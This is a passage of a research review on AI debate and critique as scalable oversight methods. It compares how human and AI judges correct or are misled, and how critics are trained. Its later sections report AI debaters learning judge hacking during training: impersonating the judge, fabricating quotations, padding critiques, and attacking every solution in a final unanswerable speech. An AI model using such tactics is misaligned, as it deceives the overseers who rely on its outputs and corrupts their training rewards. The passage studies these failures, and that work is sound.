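Even with four steps, the best number here, the chain fails almost half the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step would be best if overseer and opponent were evenly matched at equal ability, because each extra contest would lower the overall chance of success. Intermediate overseers help only when the game favours the overseer. This condition is a numerical version of Leike and colleagues' premise that evaluating is easier than doing.

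Engels and colleagues ran only single contests and calculated the results for chains of contests. They note that the steps in a real chain may depend on one another, which could make errors compound or cancel. They also prompted the opponents to be deceptive, and a model that became deceptive through training might behave differently.

### Training critics to recognise right answers

If a critic can't tell good work from bad, the evaluator has to work out which of its objections are valid. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics to avoid this problem. One model (the actor) solves a problem, the critic judges the solution and gives feedback, and the actor revises. They had trained the actor to follow feedback faithfully and kept it fixed, so bad advice could easily make it change a right answer to a wrong one.

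The obvious reward for a critic is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. Critics trained this way became too cautious. They protected right answers but weren't much better at getting wrong ones fixed. That makes sense, because a critic earns the reward by leaving a right answer alone, while feedback that repairs a wrong one is hard to write. Rewarding the improvement from the first answer to the second had the same effect, presumably because the first answer's score is already set when the critic starts writing.

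Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a repaired answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. With this reward, the critics became too aggressive, getting more wrong answers fixed but not doing enough to protect right ones. They could lose at most 0.2 by attacking a right answer, but could gain 1 by attacking a wrong one. Under all three rewards, the critics became better at judging either right answers or wrong answers, and worse at judging the other kind.

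To solve this, they trained the critic in two stages. In the first, it earned reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer was right. In the second, it earned reward when the revised answer was right, plus a smaller reward for judging the original correctly, and a penalty kept it close to the first-stage model.

On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.7% of problems alone, 51.8% with a critic trained only on example critiques, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic correctly judged 85% of the original answers, compared with 68% for the critic trained only on examples. On a set of algebra questions, the actor's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 59.5% when it followed the critic trained only on examples, and rose to 65.8% when it followed the two-stage critic.

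The separate stages matter less than these figures might suggest. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy on competition mathematics only from 48.6% to 47.6%. Dropping the reward for correct judgement and the penalty from the second stage lowered accuracy to 47.3% and the share of correct judgements from 82.8% to 77.7%.

Rewarding a critic for correct judgements requires known answers, which exist for mathematics problems but generally not for the tasks that recursive reward modelling is meant for. For those tasks, the critic has to be trained on the evaluator's verdicts instead, so it will also learn the evaluator's mistakes.

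## Do human and AI judges correct wrong answers after a debate?

Judges often correct wrong answers after a debate, but they also abandon right ones, so the rate of correction has to be compared with the rate at which judges are misled. Several early experiments compared judges who heard a debate with judges who didn't, which can show whether debate raises accuracy but not which judges changed their minds. Later experiments asked each judge the same question before and after the debate.

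### Debates about a hidden text

In two papers from 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. Debate worked better when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, and debate beat consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that this also worked with language models as debaters. Human judges were up to 88% accurate in these debates, and verdicts improved when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

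A judge who hasn't read the text may have no firm view to change, so these results are weak evidence of whether judges correct mistakes after a debate. A debater who quotes the right passage mainly supplies missing evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

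*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on problems in mathematics, programming and logic that the judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and it didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone. Accuracy could even fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

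### People with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims, for example that surgical masks stop airborne bacteria and viruses better than homemade cloth masks. They said whether each claim was true, heard three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions, and then answered again. As the consultant, GPT-4o argued for the right answer about half the time.

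Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues report that the advantage of debate was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare final accuracy under debate with final accuracy under consultancy. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, while consultancy lowered it by 7 points for mainstream judges and raised it by 5 for sceptics.

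The danger of consultancy is clearest when the judge is right and the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Human judges in this position gave up the right answer 51% of the time (61% for mainstream judges and 39% for sceptics). When the judge was wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the consultant succeeded 75% of the time. The judges did respond to the truth, but an unopposed advocate for a falsehood was also very persuasive.

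Two features of the experiment favoured debate. The debaters and consultants could cite web sources that the judges couldn't read, and this hidden evidence may again have helped debate. Also, Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from people who had already judged consultancies, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges were more practised and more careful than the group they came from, although their initial accuracy was only slightly higher.

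Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when it played a human participant, using that person's background and opinions, and the debaters knew whom it was playing. Only AI judges assessed a further set of claims about climate change. Their accuracy again fell sharply when a consultant argued for the wrong answer, but was steadier with debate.

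### Ten topics that few people know well

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects on which people would have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and images of black holes. No expert in these fields checked the statements.

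Each participant first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a narrower one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research and then gave up, and rated their confidence. Finally, they read three short rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the narrower question again.

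The debaters had to argue from the matching general belief. In the aircraft debate, one side pointed out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The study included 507 people, but its main result comes from the 92 who answered a question, read a debate and then answered the question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people who questioned a single consultant. Consultancy still raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

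The debate group's improvement is unlikely to be chance, since 19 people switched to the right answer and only 4 switched away from it. Its final accuracy of 53 out of 92 is less impressive, because someone guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

In two other parts of the study, people read the same kind of debate and answered again before they discussed it with anyone. Including the first 92, there were 324 people, and their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The numbers of people who switched in each direction, here and in Rahman and colleagues' study, give the correction and misleading rates, and also the break-even point, which is the initial accuracy above which the arguments lower accuracy overall.

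| Human judges | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Misleading rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 46% | 31% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% | 77% |
| Carro and colleagues, all three debate groups | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% | 69% |
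| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% | 48% |

In both studies, a lone consultant corrected wrong judges at least as often as a pair of debaters did. But judges who were already right were misled half as often with an opponent present in Rahman and colleagues' study, and less than half as often in Carro and colleagues'.

### Did prior beliefs get in the way?

People with a false general belief gained more from debate because they had more wrong answers to correct. In the main debate group, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while that of people with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The two groups corrected similar shares of their wrong answers, 36% and 33%, so the larger gain doesn't show that people with a false belief were more open to argument.

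Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a related question. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. Participants answered the related question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the original question beforehand. This is consistent with the benefit carrying over, but the result isn't clearly better than guessing.

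People's confidence after the debate helped somewhat to identify correct answers. In a sample that combined the main debate group with people who later took part in a discussion, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence rating of 85 or higher. But only 28% of answers had ratings that high, so a developer who trained only on confident verdicts would have to discard most of the answers.

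### AI judges who started near 85%

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, and the results varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Three other large models changed by three points or less. One reading is that AI judges don't respond to argument as people do, but the correction rates don't support that:

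| AI judge, no assigned belief | Right before | Right after | Correction rate | Misleading rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 62% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% | 63% |

Three of these models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and all five were misled less often than people in the combined groups. The models' correction rates are rough because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct, but a judge that never changed its mind would have a rate of zero.

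The AI judges mostly gained less because they began with far fewer mistakes. A judge who is right 85% of the time benefits only if the correction rate is at least 5.7 times the misleading rate. For all 324 people, it was 2.2 times. If people had started at 85% and switched at those same rates, their accuracy would have *fallen* to about 77%, slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 4's. (People who knew that much would probably have been harder to mislead, so this is only a rough comparison.)

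Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the debates gave the models little new information, whereas a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could learn something. This explanation also fits the earlier results with hidden texts.

Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to being a stubborn judge, correcting only 5 of its 28 wrong answers. But it also switched away from 17 right ones, so switching when it shouldn't have was a bigger problem than refusing to switch.

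Three small models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%, although only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. The order of the arguments explains much of the decline. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. These judges were very easy to persuade, but by the order of the arguments rather than their quality. Showing each debate in both orders reveals the bias, and averaging the two verdicts can stop either debater from benefiting from it, but neither step makes the judge better at following the arguments.

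### Beliefs supplied by a prompt

Since the large models could already answer most of the questions correctly, Carro and colleagues also tried to give them false beliefs. In a prompt, they assigned each judge either the true or the false general belief. They instructed the judge to answer authentically from that point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

Overall accuracy then began near 50%, as it had for people, and the results were still mixed. GPT-4o rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. Overall accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one.

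GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its mistakes when the prompt didn't assign it a belief. When the prompt assigned it the false belief, it corrected 4% and gave up 28 of its 33 right answers. The facts in the debates were no less convincing, so the prompt must account for most of the difference, rather than a general tendency to use debates to confirm what it already thinks.

A likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 was playing its assigned role. The debaters always argued from one of the two general beliefs, so a debate shows which answer goes with which belief. A model trying to stay in character would slip out of it less often after reading a debate, whether its character was right or wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results may partly reflect a conflict between instructions rather than real changes of belief. The human judges had no such instructions, so their results aren't directly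 comparable with GPT-5.2's.

Rahman and colleagues had also assigned beliefs through prompts, but their role-playing judges became more accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two sets of prompts may have overridden the models' knowledge to different degrees. Whatever the reason, telling a model to believe something does not reliably show how it would treat a belief of its own.

Carro and colleagues tried another method on the three small models, adjusting their internal activity to make them resemble a certain kind of person, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. Used alone, this method gave Llama and Qwen the false belief in only about a third of cases. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the small models, whichever method they used.

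### Voting and discussion

More judges might cancel out one another's mistakes. To test this with people, Carro and colleagues waited until after the experiment and sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

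Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting. Individuals in the three groups these participants came from were right 58.6% of the time after the debate, so a majority vote added about 4 percentage points and weighting by confidence added about 7. With only 72 groups, even the larger difference could be due to chance.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. One set of participants talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another set discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

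The AI panels are harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues gave each debate to two panels, one in which most judges had been assigned the true belief and one in which most had been assigned the false one. If every panel had followed its majority's assigned belief, 50% of the verdicts would have been right. After the debate, majority votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 55.3% of the time. Neither figure was significantly higher than before the debate.

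When the three copies discussed the question, those in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time and those in the majority 8%. When they had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels with a mostly true set of assigned beliefs lost the most, from 92.6% to 81.9%. (Some of this loss came from panels that never agreed, which Carro and colleagues counted as wrong.)

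So the copies tended to move towards the majority whether or not it was right. In the discussions that didn't force agreement, minority judges assigned the true belief gave up right answers 25.8% of the time, while minority judges assigned the false belief adopted right answers 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may have been more persuasive, or that the models held more firmly to the false belief. But the difference could be due to chance, so it's weak evidence for either explanation.

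Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of Claude copies fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic descriptions in their prompts, so we can't tell whether the models or the descriptions caused the difference. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven didn't help on its own.

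### When the judge can see the whole problem

The true statements in Carro and colleagues' study were facts that a judge either knew or could learn from the debaters. Elasky and colleagues studied problems where the judge had everything needed to check an answer but might not be able to check it alone. One set contained 976 competitive programming problems, where an answer was correct if it passed hidden tests. The other contained 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured squares.

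A stronger model acted as both solver and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's task was very close to the one it would have if its verdicts were used as training rewards.

Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 because plain accuracy would overrate a judge who approves everything. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions, then averages the two scores. The score for incorrect solutions combines the share of them that the judge rejected with the share of the judge's rejections that were right, so a judge who approves everything scores zero on incorrect solutions.

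The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy for each pair of models. It also shows how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge did its own checking, such as tracing the code through an example.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
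| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two results are compatible with no effect, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. A critic's objection gave these judges something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail.

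Unlike the other judges, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions when it saw them without arguments, perhaps because it could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself. Adding the critic's opinion raised its approval of correct solutions by 33 percentage points and of incorrect ones by 9. So a critic can also help by confirming that a solution is right.

When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant with its own solution, the larger Qwen judge did no better and the smaller one did worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from more text or more computation.

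### What the critic and the judge each need

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check.

The critic was better at reviewing solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, including the two where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough for debate to work. The outcome depended on how the critic compared with a judge who saw only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than this judge in the gpt-oss pair and less than a point better in the small Qwen pair.

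Improving the judge therefore makes debate less valuable. Elasky and colleagues kept the debates of the larger Qwen pair and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had produced them. Macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but under debate it rose only from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told the judge to be suspicious of the solver's defence and to work through an example independently. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge did better under consultancy, which cut the gain from debate to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable for that pair. When they read debates where the original prompt had misled the judge, they found that the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors.

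There is less evidence that judges have to check the critic's opinion in order to improve. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw that opinion scored within 3 points of the critic, but a judge who copied it without checking would also match the critic's score. The transcripts show that these judges did check, though they might have gained as much if they hadn't. Testing this would require pairing a judge who doesn't check with a critic who is better than the judge, and none of the five pairs had that combination.

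Elasky and colleagues caution that their conditions are only a hypothesis, because they tested just five pairs. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so a more general difference in ability might explain the results. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers measure the gap between critic and judge on their own tasks before relying on debate.

They also compared full debates with a shorter version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's initial opinion. In the three successful pairs, the two versions led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and their scores didn't differ measurably. Nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, which takes much less compute than a debate.

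This seems to conflict with the theory, in which repeated rounds narrow a dispute until a weak judge can settle it. But these judges could already run through a failing input or compare two grids, so the disputes probably needed little narrowing. Elasky and colleagues also measured only verdicts, without any training. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, for example by giving the debaters more varied material to learn from.

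## Can debaters win by exploiting the judge instead of being right?

Debaters can win by exploiting the judge, and in training they often learn to, unless the rules restrain them. A debater's reward depends on the verdict, so a trick that works on the judge earns the same reward as a sound argument. Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned, instead of doing the task better. Researchers call it judge hacking when the flaws are the judge's own errors or biases.

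### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether some familiar tricks sway people who hear both sides. The debates were about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent character whom readers had most suspected. Both had to stick to the facts of the story. Each gave three speeches: an account of the facts that favoured its side, an argument and a rebuttal.

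The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring.** The speech puts favourable information early, so that the judge reads the rest in its light.
- **Verbosity.** The speech is longer and includes an extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies.** The speech uses bad reasoning such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- **Jargon.** The speech uses technical or legal language that adds no content.

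Sometimes the side accusing the culprit used the technique, and sometimes the side accusing the innocent suspect did. Including one plain debate for each story, there were 68 debates.

Each of 369 people read one debate and chose which suspect they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for being right. The techniques shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If readers would split evenly on a plain debate, the honest side would win about 59% of the time when it used a technique and 41% when its opponent did. Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone, since only some participants saw each one.

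Before any person read a rewritten debate, Liu and colleagues showed it to six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge switched towards the side using the technique and none switched away. Otherwise they generated it again. The debates people read were therefore not typical examples of the techniques, so the result is a poor guide to how much ordinary rhetoric matters. But training also selects whatever works on a judge, so the result is a reasonable guide to what a trained debater might find.

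A more serious limitation is that the opponent's speeches were unchanged from the plain debate. When one side added a straw man, the other never pointed it out, even though the opponent's role is to expose bad reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 8.6 points would remain if the opponent could respond.

There is weak evidence that a reply might help. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But the researchers asked about this after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Only 30% of participants identified the side that had used a technique, and 11% identified the technique itself.

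Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so each figure comes from a different pair of stories. People may have favoured the first speaker, or the stories in which the honest side spoke second may have been harder.

Findings about AI persuasion without an opponent are weaker evidence about debate. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Kellin Pelrine of the research organisation FAR.AI reported that AI persuasion doesn't automatically favour the truth. That concerns any judge, but unopposed persuasion only shows what people accept when nobody objects. Consultancy also lacks an opponent, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, adding one halved the share of initially correct judges who gave up their answer. Such persuasion would threaten debate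 more directly if the honest side were the weaker speaker, or if its best reply were too long or technical for the judge to follow.

### Training that changes the answers

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use. Training might lead debaters to find tricks on their own, or it might make them better at exposing each other's tricks.

In an early experiment in training debaters, Anthropic's 2023 project did not show a significant increase in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first such increase in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They expected more skilled debaters to produce better verdicts if models improved at refuting arguments as fast as they improved at making them. But both projects assigned each debater an answer to defend, and half of those answers were wrong, so debaters could become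 better advocates without learning to choose the right answer.

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, Alice chose the answer, so training could make Alice's answers more accurate. One model, in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, and the judge could solve about 67% of them unaided. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

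Kenton and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

- In ordinary RLAIF, the judge read Alice's solution and voted on whether its final answer was right.
- In debate, Bob added a short critique before the vote.
- With verified rewards, a program compared Alice's answer with the known one. This gave an approximate upper limit on what the other two could achieve.

In the first two kinds, the researchers used the known answers only to measure performance. This setup imitates tasks where nobody has an answer key, and it lets them see when a rising reward no longer means better work.

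They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. If the judge accepts *TP* right solutions and *FP* wrong ones, and rejects *TN* wrong solutions and *FN* right ones, then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, 70 of them right, and the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If Alice then finds a way of writing that gets all 70 right solutions and 27 of the 30 wrong ones accepted, the MCC falls to 0.27. Her average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.97, although she solves no more problems than before.

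With ordinary RLAIF, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's reliability fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak.

| Training | Peak accuracy | What happened to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLAIF | 72.6% | Reliability fell steadily |
| Debate | 74.7% | Reliability stayed stable for much longer |
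| Verified rewards | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and verified rewards, but that gap was under 5 points, so the gain at the peak was only about 2 points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but this understates the uncertainty because, as they acknowledge, it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled three runs of ordinary RLAIF and four of debate with different settings, and had only one run with verified rewards.

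Holding accuracy near the peak is probably the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and the reward is higher than ever at that point. But debate trains more slowly, because it needed a learning rate a quarter as large to remain stable and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

The runs also offered some evidence on whether debaters cycle between honesty and lying, as Irving and colleagues worried they might. When Kenton and colleagues matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, no clear cycles appeared. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and Alice at around 40%.

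### What Alice and Bob learned to do

In ordinary RLAIF, Alice learned to impersonate the judge or Bob in comments added to solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Alice also used more authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge was not trained and only Alice's writing had changed.

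Tricks like these are easy to learn because they work on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, verified rewards led to much more overfitting, with Alice doing better on the training problems and worse on new ones. The reward from the judge carried over to new problems much more readily. Their explanation is that an exploitable error in the judge may be the same for every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. A developer who leaves a few hackable questions in a large training set may therefore see the hacking spread well beyond them.

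With Bob in the game, Alice mostly didn't develop these habits, though the shortcuts remained. Bob learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes.

Bob's good behaviour depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and took away reward for going over. Even at 150 words, Bob used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without restrictions on the players.

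So the judge was stable in these results partly because someone saw what went wrong and chose a 150-word limit, which prevents padding. That limit may not suit other tasks, because a critic who finds a subtle flaw in a long proof or a large patch may need more words to explain it.

Kenton and colleagues tried some alternatives that did worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than ordinary RLAIF. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. A critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

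### A weaker judge, and misleading prompts

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps more when the judge is weaker. They stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited the verdict to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely that the judge could solve the problems on its own.

The judge's reliability now fell fastest when it saw only Alice's solution, more slowly when it also saw Bob's critique, and slowest when Alice could reply to Bob. With all three speeches, its final accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with two. The normal judge had gained nothing from Alice's reply, presumably because it could already check most of Bob's points.

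The speeches were less encouraging. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In replies, Alice used capital letters and accused Bob of dishonesty. Bob alone easily swayed the judge, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it also heard Alice's reply. The debaters' bluffs may partly cancel out, which helps the verdict without making either debater honest.

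The experiments with misleading prompts support the same conclusion. Alice's accuracy recovered from the misleading prompts with and without debate, but under ordinary RLAIF it then declined as before. When both players had misleading prompts and the judge was weak, Bob's invented errors made the verdicts worse, but peak accuracy was still close to normal.

### Was the judge stubborn?

Kenton and colleagues tried to train Bob to convince the judge of the truth, and their results bear directly on whether debate needs a persuadable judge. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to get the judge to agree. They left open whether this was because the judge stuck to its first assessment or because its votes were too noisy to learn from.

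These explanations make different predictions. Suppose the judge rejects a certain wrong solution in 30% of votes after a poor critique. A sound critique might raise this to 31% if the judge is stubborn. If the judge is responsive but noisy, it might raise it to 40%, with a lot of variation between sets of eight votes. To distinguish the two critiques with reasonable confidence, Bob would need about 17,000 votes on each (around 2,100 debates) in the stubborn case and about 180 votes on each (23 debates) in the noisy case.

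A direct test would collect many votes from the judge on solutions with known flaws under three conditions: no critique, a sound critique that someone has verified, and an irrelevant critique of the same length. A stubborn judge's average vote would barely change with either critique. A noisy judge's average would shift with the sound critique, even though single votes remained unpredictable. If both critiques shifted the average equally, the judge would be responding to the presence of criticism rather than its content.

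Another test would repeat the training with 64 votes per debate instead of eight, which would cut the random variation in each reward by almost two-thirds. Bob should then learn noticeably faster if noise was the problem, but not if the judge barely responds.

In the preliminary runs, long critiques swayed the judge on almost every problem, so it could be persuaded. If Bob's honest critiques didn't sway it, it was persuadable by the wrong things, which is worse for debate than not being persuadable at all.

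Some of the resistance may also have an innocent explanation. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. If Bob correctly points out such a step, the judge still has to work out the answer independently, so keeping the original verdict could be reasonable. Scoring the judge on whether it correctly assesses Alice's reasoning would show how much this matters.

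Reading the judge's reasoning after Bob's honest critiques would also help. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about Elasky and colleagues' experiments, recommends checking whether a judge verifies critiques or treats them as testimony.

### A critic that rejected everything

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. Alice's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more with a critic than without one. But the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

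Bob learned to harshly criticize every solution as incomplete or not a proof, regardless of its merits. In debates with four speeches, Bob first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when Alice could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, was also misled, but more slowly and less severely.

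Alice kept improving while the judge rejected good work, probably because training compares each solution with others to the same problem. Suppose half of Alice's attempts are right, and the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.06, so a right solution earns 0.04 more than average and a wrong one 0.04 less. A judge who accepts 90% of right solutions and 82% of wrong ones gives exactly the same incentive. Rejecting right and wrong solutions more often by the same amount therefore doesn't change the incentive, as long as the judge still rejects wrong ones more often.

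But the incentive is much weaker than it should be. A judge who accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones would reward a right solution 0.35 more than average, nearly nine times as much. If Bob's attacks become so effective that the judge rejects everything, right and wrong solutions earn the same reward and Alice learns nothing.

The two projects differed in several ways at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
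|---|---|---|
| Problems | The debaters had plenty of room to improve | The debaters could already solve most of them |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Length limit | 50 to 150 words for a critique | 768 tokens (word fragments) for each piece of text |
| Runs | Three of ordinary RLAIF, four of debate | One of each kind |
| Judge's reliability during debate training | Stable for much longer than without debate | Fell as the judge rejected more correct solutions |

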